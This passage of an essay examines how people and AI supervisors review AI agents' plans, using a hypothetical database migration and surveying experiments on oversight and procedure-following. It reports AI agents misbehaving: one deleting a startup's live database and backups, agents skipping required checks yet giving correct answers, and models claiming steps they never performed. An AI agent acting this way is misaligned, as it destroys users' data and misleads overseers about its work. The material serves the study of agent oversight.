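### A hazard that the procedure exposes

The top row of the worksheet shows the most dangerous gap in the procedure. Suppose the command in step 8 has no effect because shop-web keeps using a saved copy of its old settings. The shop works normally but still uses db-old-1. A week later, the database manager checks the evidence for the hold, two matching counts from before the switch. Both are accurate, so the manager releases the hold and the agent deletes the live database. The copy on db-new-1 lacks a week of new customers and address changes.

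In the six-line plan, a reviewer could also ask what happens if the agent doesn't switch the traffic over, but "Make sure it works" comes next and seems to cover this. It may not, because the agent might only open the shop's home page, which would still load from the old server. The procedure lists exactly two checks, so the reviewer can see that neither comes after the switch.

The planner can fix this by adding a precondition to step 12 that shop-web is reading from and writing to db-new-1. Step 7 needs the opposite precondition, that shop-web is still using db-old-1. This would prevent a late check from leading the agent to delete the live database.

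### A hazard that stays hidden

The shop also has a call centre, whose staff change customers' addresses with a different program. That program writes directly to db-old-1, and nobody told the agent about it. The call centre is closed at 02:00 on Sunday, so the counts match. From Monday morning, the staff save new addresses to the old server all week, and then the agent deletes them.

None of the 72 questions is about this program. Each guide word is a prompt to consider how a listed step could go wrong, but here the agent does every step correctly. The precise wording may even make the problem harder to notice. A reviewer who reads "Switch traffic over" might ask "Which traffic?", but "Switch shop-web" seems to leave no need to ask.

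Bridges and Clark include an optional guide word, "missing", for steps the writer left out. It helped at a plant where operators regularly refilled a system that fed catalyst to a reactor. The procedure had no step for closing a drain valve or for checking later that it was closed. The operators on the review team recalled that classroom training did not mention the valve and hands-on training did not always cover it. The team concluded that fluid could well flow back from the reactor, especially with new operators. Bridges and Clark recommend including one senior and one junior operator in such a review.

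"Missing" worked there because people who knew the job were in the room. The shop's database manager may know nothing about the call centre's software. The hold could require a list of programs that still use the old server, as the hold for the shop's orders did, but a planner can fill in every heading without thinking to add that requirement.

Adding a step after step 9 that makes db-old-1 reject all changes would be better still. The call centre's first address change on Monday morning would then fail with an error message while all the data was still there. The new step would also reveal a failed switch, because shop-web would be unable to save anything. It would add six questions to the review.

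### A hazard that the format creates

Step 4 has everything a verification step should have, but it may pass even when the restore in step 3 has failed. Suppose the shop's developers also use test-1, and another program loads a fresh copy of the customer database onto it at 01:00 every night. If the backup file is damaged and the restore fails without an error message, the developers' copy will still be there. Nobody has opened an account since 01:00, so the counts match and the check passes.

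The backup would be just as bad under the six-line plan, but a reviewer of that plan can see that nobody has tested it and may ask for a test. With the procedure, the reviewer sees a test with a number in it and moves on. The grid has eight ticks for steps 2 and 3, and for seven of them the reviewer relies on step 4 to catch the error. The database manager then relies on the same result at the hold.

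Something close to this could have happened at GitLab, which hosts software projects. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes an engineer trying to restart a failed copy from the main database server to a secondary one. The engineer meant to clear the secondary server but deleted about 300 GB from the main one, which is the "wrong object" error for step 7. The storage area for the daily backups turned out to be empty because the backup program was the wrong version and had been failing. The receiving mail server had rejected the emails reporting the failures.

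GitLab also had a test database, which a separate process filled daily from disk snapshots. If anyone had "verified the backups" by counting records there, the counts would have looked normal. The company restored its service from a snapshot that happened to be six hours old, and lost changes to about 5,000 projects.

The usual method of review might miss a false check. Bridges and Clark advise teams not to analyse steps that begin with words such as "check" or "verify", since those steps will come up anyway as safeguards against errors in other steps. Skipping them saves time at a plant where the team knows its gauges, but it is riskier for an AI plan, because the model may have written a check that doesn't read what it is meant to read. A reviewer who asks "What if step 4 looks at the wrong object?" is led to ask what else is on test-1.

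One remedy is to add a precondition that test-1 holds no database named "customers" before the restore begins. After losing his database, Grigorev set up a nightly test that avoids the problem. It creates a new database from the latest backup, counts the records in one table, and later deletes the previous night's test database. Because the database is new each night, a failed restore should leave no records to count.

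### Sorting the questions by what nobody can undo

At 15 seconds each, the 72 questions take 18 minutes. Real reviews can be much slower. After a fatal explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Texas in 1989, a team applied seven guide words to about 700 steps in the procedures for the rebuilt plant. According to Bridges and Clark, the meetings took two and a half weeks at 40 hours a week, or about 73 seconds per question. At that rate, the database review would take nearly an hour and a half. The Phillips team was also working out remedies, so an ordinary approval should be quicker, but the 21 questions that need other information could easily take more than 15 seconds each.

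Bridges and Clark recommend using the full set of guide words only where the consequences could be extremely large. For less hazardous work, they ask only what happens if the step is not performed and what happens if it is performed wrong. A reviewer can apply the same idea within one plan by sorting the steps according to whether anyone could undo the damage from a mistake.

| Group | Steps | Questions in full review | Questions after sorting |
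|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes data, or could overwrite it | 3, 5, 7, 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Changes something that the agent can change back | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 24 | 8 |
| Reads, waits or asks | 4, 6, 10, 11 | 24 | 8 |
| Total | | 72 | 40 |

This cuts the review to 10 minutes at 15 seconds per question, or 49 minutes at the Phillips team's pace. Steps 3 and 5 are in the top group because they could do damage if run on the wrong server. If the agent restored the backup to db-old-1 by mistake, it might overwrite the original with an untested file.

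Which group a step belongs to also depends on timing. The agent can reverse the switch in step 8 without loss while account changes are still paused. Once customers start using the new server, switching back would leave their latest changes on it. A reviewer who sorts steps by their verbs alone would miss this.

The shorter review would still find the failed switch, because "not performed" applies to step 8. It is less likely to find the false check. "Performed wrong" covers it in principle, but Bridges and Clark warn that the two-question version relies on an experienced leader to fill the gaps. Adding "wrong object" for steps 4 and 6 brings the total to only 42 and tests the checks that everything else relies on.

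The planner can also shorten the top group by making deletions reversible. After its outage, Atlassian committed to using "soft deletes", which hide data for a time before removing it, throughout its systems. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that the backups were on the same storage volume and that a single command removed both. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

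The shop's step 12 could therefore become "Mark 'customers' on db-old-1 for deletion in 30 days". The reviewer would still need to confirm whether the command marks data for deletion or erases it permanently. Atlassian's script could do either, and TechRadar (2022) quotes the company's explanation that somebody had run it in the wrong mode and with the wrong list.

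## Experiments on people and models reviewing AI plans

The guide-word grid for the shop's database can't show how many hazards a real reviewer would find. Several experiments have measured how well people and AI models catch errors in agents' plans, records of what agents did, or finished work. Most of the people did poorly and were often confident when they were wrong.

### Plans that look right

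The study of plan-then-execute agents by He and colleagues comes closest to plan approval. The agent's first plan was sound for three of the six everyday tasks and flawed for the other three. Participants were split into four groups, which could edit the plans, correct the agent's actions during execution, do both, or do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans and counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 out of 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

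In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, 50% and 51% of the answers were right. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 50%. Across all four groups, people were right 75% to 97% of the time on the three tasks with sound first plans, but only 3% to 27% of the time on the other three. Being able to edit the plan made no consistent difference.

In one flawed plan, a single step combined two actions, buying euros and selling dollars. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it omitted one of the transactions. The tutorial had covered this rule, and the screen had a button for splitting a step in two, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with a correct result. A format check for steps with two actions could probably have caught the error before anyone read the plan.

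Editing also made good plans worse. In a task about setting alarms, the agent got the right result for 89% to 95% of the people who had to accept its plan, but for only 75% to 82% of those who could edit it. So if an approver edits a plan, someone should review the new version too.

The scoring was a little harsh. The researchers rated the plan for a credit card payment as flawed, but the fully automatic agent still got the right result 78% of the time, so people had some reason to trust the plan. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot. The plans already had numbered steps and substeps, so numbering alone doesn't seem to make people sceptical.

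Some errors arose when the agent carried out the plan. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, those who could correct the agent's actions got the right result 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could do neither.

### Prompts that make people question a plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would catch more errors if they had to answer a question about the plan before judging it. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI plan and a finished draft. Three of the plans contained one planted error, which was an incorrect step, a missing step or a set of needless steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any error.

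The researchers compared four groups:

- One group picked a step and identified an assumption the AI had made in choosing it.
- Another picked the step that seemed most critical and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third answered both kinds of question.
- A control group just clicked "Proceed".

Participants then wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error in a flawed plan or raised no false objection to a sound one.

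The assumptions group was the most accurate and the what-if group was the least accurate. The difference between them was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Answering both kinds of question was no better than answering only the kind about assumptions.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is hard to interpret. As printed, it gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). But it also shows people being more accurate on the plans with errors, and the raw results show the opposite. The analysis may have mistakenly counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones, in which case the assumptions question roughly halved the odds of an inaccurate answer. Until the researchers clarify this, the comparison between the two kinds of question is safer to rely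 on.

The poor result for the what-if question matters here because the question resembles those in a hazard review. However, participants asked it about only one step, which they chose themselves, whereas a guide-word review covers every step. If the error was in another step, or if a step was missing, the question may have drawn their attention away from the problem. The planted errors also made the writing worse but not dangerous. Participants could also judge the draft instead of the plan. In separate interviews with 12 people, five read the draft first and only four started with the plan.

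In one interview, the assumptions question helped a participant who wasn't sure how to begin checking the work. The participant went back to one step and realised that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. In a procedure, this would be an unmet precondition. A list of preconditions might prompt the same discovery if the planner includes the right ones.

Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not make them more accurate. Counting the errors reviewers find is therefore a better way to judge a format than asking reviewers what they think of it.

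### Requirements and assumptions on the screen

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience of agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to carry out tasks. Its screen shows the plan, a record of each action, summaries and screenshots.

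In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed. Many participants found the record long and repetitive.

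The researchers then tried three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, and the second was a written summary with links to the evidence. The third, called a specification, listed the assumptions behind the answer and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. For a question about the price of museum membership, for example, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests. Participants judged finished answers, some of which were wrong.

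| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display was tested with different tasks, so some of the differences between displays may be due to the tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Participants were least accurate on wrong answers with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on the steps.

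For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links from each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the counts in this table:

| | Original display | With requirements and assumptions |
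|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch more wrong answers. Its small advantage in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the original display. With the new display, people caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference includes zero. They were also more confident when they missed an error, though the increase is only slightly larger than chance could easily explain.

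A study this small could also have missed a useful benefit. If each judgement is independent, an improvement would have to raise the share of wrong answers caught from 54% to about 88% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it with 24 wrong answers per display.

### What this means for the procedure format

The requirements and assumptions in the new display resemble the preconditions and expected results in a procedure. If a tidy list made people more confident without helping them find errors, a tidy procedure might do the same. One participant accepted answers because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. The false backup check in the shop's database plan could lead a reviewer to accept that plan in the same way.

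However, the researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's record, and they ticked requirements that the agent wrongly reported it had met. They suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence. The study did not test verification steps that get their evidence from a separate program, as well-written ones do. Such steps help less before approval, because the agent hasn't run them yet. The preconditions are also only the agent's claims unless the plan names an observation for each one. The study is therefore a good reason to show the reviewer a precondition as met only when something other than the agent has checked it.

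The participants' task also differed from approving a plan. They judged whether a finished answer was right, and they could search the web and work out the answer themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the displays. Someone approving the deletion of a database can't try it first, so the wording of the plan could have a larger effect, good or bad.

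The participants also had no set of questions to work through. Nine of the 12 checked things that were easy to check, such as arithmetic, while participants missed errors elsewhere. With a guide-word grid, the reviewer examines every step, including those that look fine. The study is good evidence that adding requirements and assumptions to the screen isn't enough by itself, but much weaker evidence about trained people doing a systematic review.

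### Where checking breaks down

A more recent study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), shows where people go wrong when they check an agent's work. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. In two others, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The code in the remaining two was correct. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

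Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Fatigue from hundreds of approval requests can't explain this, because each person had only six tasks. The researchers traced what people did in each case:

| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
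| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

The biggest drop is from 65 to 40. In most of the cases that make up this drop, people checked the code only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. The supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Once people looked at a relevant risk, they usually found the defect.

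This is the best support in these experiments for asking set questions, though it is indirect. A reviewer who applied the guide word "omitted" to each kind of transaction would have to ask what happens if the program leaves out refunds. But the researchers did not give the participants guide words, and the participants were checking finished code that they could run.

Programming skill also seems to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An approver may therefore need to know more about databases than about agents.

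People also did better after they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were about as likely to do extra checks in both rounds, but recognised the defect more often in the second. Some of the improvement may come from practice, or from suspecting a trick. One participant reported checking more thoroughly because there might be "a trap in the questions".

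A visible failure may help reviewers only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, one training session with planted errors won't keep a reviewer alert for long.

### AI supervisors at irreversible actions

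AI models can do this kind of checking too. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five models as supervisors of agents in an online shop's simulated back office. The agents refunded late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The tasks contained traps, such as an out-of-date refund policy or an important memo with an unremarkable title.

Each supervisor followed 87 recorded runs, of which 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded, without knowing how each had ended. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent continue or replace the action. It could intervene only once per run.

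To measure the effect, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention. They let the original agent continue five times after the supervisor's action and five times after its own. If it succeeded five times with the intervention and once without, the gain was 80 percentage points. The supervisor therefore got no credit for runs that the agent would have rescued by itself.

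| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in successful runs | Average gain on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points |

The supervisors intervened in nearly all the failing runs and left most of the successful ones alone. The people in the other experiments did much worse, although their tasks differed too much for a fair comparison. Most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent, so the supervisors might have recognised its style. But they raised false alarms on a smaller share of the weaker agents' successes than of the stronger agent's, which suggests that they were not simply suspicious of the weaker agents.

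Rescuing a run was much harder than intervening in it. A supervisor at a hold point might not need to rescue the run, since it could stop the agent and call a person. But a supervisor that intervened hadn't necessarily found the real fault. A typical run gave it about 17 opportunities to intervene, so it could have objected to something else.

GPT-6.1 Sol was better at explaining failures than at preventing them. When it saw the complete record of a failed run and knew that the run had failed, its suggested corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points. When it supervised the same 62 runs live, it raised the rate by 30.6 points. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between the tests. A company choosing a model to review plans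 should therefore test it on plans whose outcomes the model doesn't know, because skill at explaining past failures may not carry over.

The high proportion of failing runs also makes the supervisors look more practical than they might be in ordinary work. If one run in 100 were heading for failure, a supervisor with Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates would raise roughly eight false alarms for each real problem. False alarms did almost no harm in this simulation because the agent usually finished the job anyway, but at a hold point each one would summon a person.

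A supervisor of a live run also has more information than someone reading a plan, because it can see which documents the agent has opened and what its tools have returned. It can see, for example, that an agent is about to issue a refund without having read the current policy. If a plan says only "Issue the refund due under the policy", the reviewer doesn't know which policy the agent will read. A precondition that names the document and its date would give the reviewer some of that information.

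### Language models as hazard analysts

Supervisors respond to whatever looks wrong, whereas a hazard analysis works through a fixed set of questions. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses language models for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method. For each control action, the STPA questions cover what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. These questions closely resemble the guide words.

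With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A long list can still miss the important hazard. The model has to answer every question, but it may describe a trivial problem or wrongly mark a question as not applicable.

The quality of the model also matters. The researchers had the tool analyse its own design, then counted how many of 29 principles for running such a tool safely appeared in the analysis. Two strong Claude models together produced 26, while a weaker pair working through the same kind of grid produced 15. A program checked for the principles by searching for particular wording, so it may have missed some or credited a passing mention.

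A model's answers can also change from one run to the next. In a test by Canale and Soulis, GPT-6 Luna looked at the same 62 failed runs twice and chose the same step to correct in 74% of them. If a model fills in the guide-word grid for a plan, running it several times would probably find more hazards, but it would also produce more false alarms for a person to sort through.

The STPA tool automatically checks a draft for faults such as vague wording and missing links between hazards and constraints. If it finds an error, it won't produce the version meant for other people unless an engineer writes down a reason to override the block. The engineer can always read the faulty draft. This feature would be easy to copy for AI plans. A planner could withhold a plan from the approver until it passes the format check, while letting a developer see what went wrong.

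### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gave trained reviewers the same hazardous plans in both free text and procedure format, so they don't show whether the format helps reviewers find more hazards or only makes them think they have.

An experiment comparing procedures with free text would need at least three versions of each plan: free text as an agent normally writes it, a procedure, and free text with all the facts in the procedure, including the exact names, values and checks. If reviewers did equally well with the procedure and the detailed free text, but worse with the ordinary text, the benefit would come from the added facts, not the layout. The format could still be useful because it makes the planner supply those facts.

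Half of the reviewers should use guide words with every version of the plans, and the other half should review them in their own way. Otherwise, a benefit from the guide words could be mistaken for a benefit from the format. All reviewers should first practise and see their results, because Holland and Rose found that newcomers to structured instructions can do worse with them than with prose.

The choice of hazards could decide the result, because the procedure will almost certainly do better if every planted hazard is a missing check or a vague name. The experiment should also include hazards that the text doesn't mention, like the call centre's program, and checks that look convincing but read the wrong data. Some plans should be safe, and reviewers should have the same amount of time for each version. They should rate their confidence in each decision, since a format that makes reviewers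 more confident in their mistakes could be worse than no set format.

A moderately sized study could test this. Suppose reviewers find 40% of the hazards in one version and 55% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need about 170 judgements of hazardous plans per version. If each reviewer judges five hazardous plans in each version, 34 reviewers would be enough to compare the formats, or 68 to compare them separately with and without guide words. The real number would be somewhat higher because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. It would still probably be lower than the 248 people in the study by He and colleagues or the 214 in the one by Ghosh and colleagues, although trained reviewers are harder to recruit. Researchers could run the same comparison on AI models much more cheaply, but a format that helps a model might not help a person.

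## When execution departs from the written plan

The database manager approves the twelve steps in the shop's plan. If the agent does something else, the review is no longer much of a guide to the hazards. But following the steps exactly can also cause harm, for instance if a server has developed a fault since the review. People who work with written procedures have argued about this problem for decades.

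### Plans as resources for action

Suchman (1985), an anthropologist at Xerox, argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* that plans are resources people use when they decide how to act, and don't determine what people do. An instruction's meaning depends on the situation in which someone carries it out, and nobody can describe every situation in advance.

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) gives the example of the checklist that pilots complete before landing. Most of the items are mechanical, such as lowering the landing gear, so software could do them. But landing approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities, so pilots still have to judge when to do each item.

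Counting accidents can't show how dangerous it is to depart from procedures, because people also depart from them when nothing goes wrong. Crews did so on the ordinary flights that Berman observed, though this doesn't show that departures are harmless either. Dekker raises the problem as an objection to the first of two views of safety he contrasts, in which the procedure is the safest known way to do the job and accidents happen when people don't follow it. A study for an aircraft manufacturer seems to support that view, because it found that departures from basic procedures were a primary factor in almost 100 accidents.

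In the second view, safety comes from people's skill at judging when a procedure fits and how to adapt it when it doesn't. Aircraft mechanics may have half an hour to deal with several faults, without the right parts. Their supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanics followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite the shortages.

A crash near Halifax, Canada, in 1998 shows the dilemma. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot suggested descending fast and dumping fuel early. The captain wanted to work through the smoke and fire checklists before deciding about the fuel. The fire spread, and all 229 people on board died. Canadian investigators later concluded that the crew could not have landed safely even if they had headed straight for Halifax at their first urgent radio call. Adapting would probably not have saved them,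 though the crew couldn't have known that at the time.

Dekker calls this a double bind, because people can fail to adapt when they should, or adapt and get it wrong. Stricter enforcement makes people wait for more evidence before they depart from a procedure, while more freedom leads to more failed improvisations. Dekker wants organisations to find out why practice differs from the procedures, and to train people to adapt. One suggestion is for airlines to teach pilots which tasks to drop first when overloaded. French-speaking safety specialists similarly distinguish between rule-based safety and managed safety, which relies on front-line expertise. FonCSI, a French industrial safety foundation, held a seminar in 2022 on how to combine the two.

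### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

Nuclear operators have less freedom than mechanics because they must follow their EOPs step by step. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) tested whether following the steps is enough to handle an emergency. Up to 11 crews at each of two plants faced their plant's versions of two emergencies in its training simulator. The researchers analysed videotapes of 38 runs in total.

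In one version, reactor water leaked into a low-pressure cooling system and from there into a second system. The EOPs included a procedure for such leaks, but operators could reach it only through a step that checked for radiation in a neighbouring building. Six of the nine crews got to that step before the radiation appeared, and two left for another procedure without reaching it. The rules gave these eight crews no way back, but three of them opened the leak procedure for guidance anyway. Seven of the nine crews isolated the first leaking system, five of them based on their own assessment rather than a written step.

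In another version, crews lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. They restored it by opening valves and then, as the rules required, returned to their previous procedure, which included a step to close those valves. Two other instructions were to start safety injection, an emergency supply of water to the reactor, if the pressure or the water level in the pressurizer was too low. The pressure and water level had fallen mainly because the reactor was cooling down, but two crews also had an undetected leak.

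| Written instruction | Crews it applied to | Crews that did not follow it | Crews that were right not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the water valves | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Start injection if pressure is below 1,830 psi | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Start injection if the level is below 4% | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Unnecessary injection could have cut off the water supply again or delayed the recovery. Like the other crews, the two with the leak blamed the cooling for the pressure, but they were wrong. One of them started injection later, when a different reading reached its limit.

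Crews usually discussed such a departure and got the shift supervisor's agreement. One operator agreed that injection would not help, but added, "by the letter of the law I don't want to get in trouble". The crew decided to watch the water level and start injection if it didn't recover. The level did recover.

Operators did not always use the freedom they had. In a third version, a caution allowed them to start injection if conditions "degraded". Most crews didn't realise the decision was theirs and waited until the plant reached a limit that came with an explicit instruction.

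The researchers designed the emergencies to be awkward and timed the radiation to appear after the step that checked for it, so the study can't show how often EOPs fail to fit a real emergency. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that crews who followed the EOPs by rote would eventually have reached steps that prevented severe core damage, though the plant would have been in much worse condition by then. That matters because about one crew in ten in each version failed to work out what was wrong.

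### Adherence with a way to amend

The best argument for strict adherence is that when someone replaces an approved step, nobody has reviewed the replacement. The two crews with the leak had sensible reasons for leaving out the injection, but a reviewer with more time might have asked what else could explain the low pressure. Strict adherence doesn't require people to carry out a step they can see is harmful, as long as they have a defined way to stop and change the procedure.

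The crews in the simulator did something like this informally when they gave a reason, checked other instruments and asked the supervisor. The NRC's licensing rules make the process formal for emergencies. Plant staff may depart from a licence condition if they must act at once to protect the public and see no adequate alternative within the rules, but a licensed senior operator must approve the action first.

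An AI agent's situation differs in two ways. The shift supervisor is in the control room, whereas the person who approved the agent's plan may be asleep. On the other hand, operators can't pause a reactor that is losing water, but an agent can usually stop copying a database without making anything worse. When stopping is safe, there is less reason to let the agent improvise.

### Right answers without the procedure

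An agent can also depart from a procedure that fits well. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first large tests of how well agents follow standard operating procedures (SOPs). It has more than 1,800 tasks from ten kinds of work, such as registering patients and classifying dangerous goods. A language model drafted the procedures and experts checked them. The researchers then made some of them more realistic by adding irrelevant details and unnecessary tools. Two common types of agent completed only 27% and 48% of the tasks.

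Newer models do much better. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested four models on 13 sets of SOP-Bench tasks in July and August 2026. The best, Kimi K2.5, got the right answer while following the procedure in 85.5% of runs. This definition of following is generous, since the agent had to use only half of the tools the procedure called for, in any order.

Better wording accounts for some of the improvement. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek V3.2 got 61% of answers right with the original procedures. The researchers then rewrote them with exact tool names, numerical thresholds, instructions for unusual cases, and keywords such as MUST and MAY. The score rose to 83%, or 78% if only runs that followed the procedure count. In early trials, adding the keywords alone made almost no difference.

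The models sometimes got the right answer without doing all the required work. On tasks that required checks on business customers, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that used fewer than half of the expected tools. A manager who had approved the checks and then saw the right answer would have assumed that the agent had done them.

Schabert and Peters tried to prevent this by having a server release each step only after the agent had reported on the previous one. The table gives percentages of all runs, first with the whole procedure in view and then with one step at a time.

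| Model | Followed the procedure | Followed it and got the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 → 95 | 61.0 → 67.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 → 97 | 78.6 → 79.0 |
| GLM 5 | 92 → 99 | 84.8 → 82.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 → 99 | 85.5 → 83.8 |

The share of runs that reached a correct answer without following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.3% or less. But only Ministral, the smallest model, became clearly more accurate, and the method cost two to three times as much. It also did badly on some procedures with many branches, where the agent needed to look ahead. When following the procedure is defined as using every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 followed it slightly less often with one step at a time. The researchers warn that this stricter measure is unreliable because the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task requires.

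Strict execution also exposes faults in the procedure. In a customer service procedure, a badly ordered branch led agents to escalate cases before checking whether they were already resolved. The fault did more damage when agents received one step at a time. It was visible in the record of each step, and another AI agent reordered the branch in under a minute.

The researchers had to leave out a set of warehouse tasks because the barcode tool they relied on was faulty. An agent that followed the procedure got the wrong answer in 41% of cases, and agents that avoided the tool scored higher. This is Dekker's double bind again, since a rule that forced agents to use the tool would have made the results worse. But an agent that avoids a faulty tool without reporting it leaves the fault in place for everyone else.

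### Current scores and types of failure

*BizAgentBench* (2026) tests more recent models on long business tasks. A run succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal, meets the process requirements and does nothing forbidden. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of its runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. When GPT-6 Sol had to succeed three times in a row, its score fell to 40.0%.

Claude Opus 5, the best model, violated a process requirement or a prohibition in only 2 of its 50 runs, so at least 16 of its 18 failures came solely from not reaching the goal. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, committed such violations in 125 of 150 runs. Models broke process requirements more often than prohibitions, which suggests that they are better at avoiding forbidden actions than at completing required ones.

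Yuan and colleagues classified 557 failed runs from their cockpit tests, all by four models that showed their reasoning. In 54.4%, the model left out a step that it had carried out in another run, or undid a correct setting, for no visible reason. In 39.1%, it gave a reason for doing something that conflicted with the aircraft's handbook. One model left a standby battery off because it wrongly believed that the fire procedure required this. Another decided that an electrical fire warning light must be left over from a fire that was already out. In other runs, a model listed a step and later left it out without explanation, or claimed at the end to have done a step that it hadn't.

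The mistakes that models gave reasons for are more worrying because different models made the same ones, so a second model reviewing the first one's departures from the plan might accept a bad reason. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on 20 tasks where these shared mistakes were common, compared with 80% on 20 other tasks that were about equally hard for weak models.

These models had no handbook to read, so the result shows what may happen when an agent relies on general knowledge, and why a plan needs the facts about the particular aircraft or server. Anand and colleagues did give agents the manuals when testing whether they followed company rules, but none of the six models reached very high compliance. One recurring failure was changing data before the required checks.

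### Procedures turned into programs

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a company's rules into text resembling a program. For a credit card application, the main routine collects the customer's details, calls a routine for each required check, and submits the application only if every check passes. Each checking routine names the tool to use and must return a verdict and the evidence for it. A second piece of software tracks progress through the program and shows the model only the current routine, which averages about 570 characters, compared with about 10,000 for the full rules.

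The software also logs each call and its result, so a reader can find any verdict without evidence, any action out of order, and any application submitted before the checks were complete.

The researchers tested six models on 125 banking tasks from SOPBench, a different benchmark from Amazon's SOP-Bench. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the models passed.

| Model | Original rules | Program text | Program text, one routine at a time |
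|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
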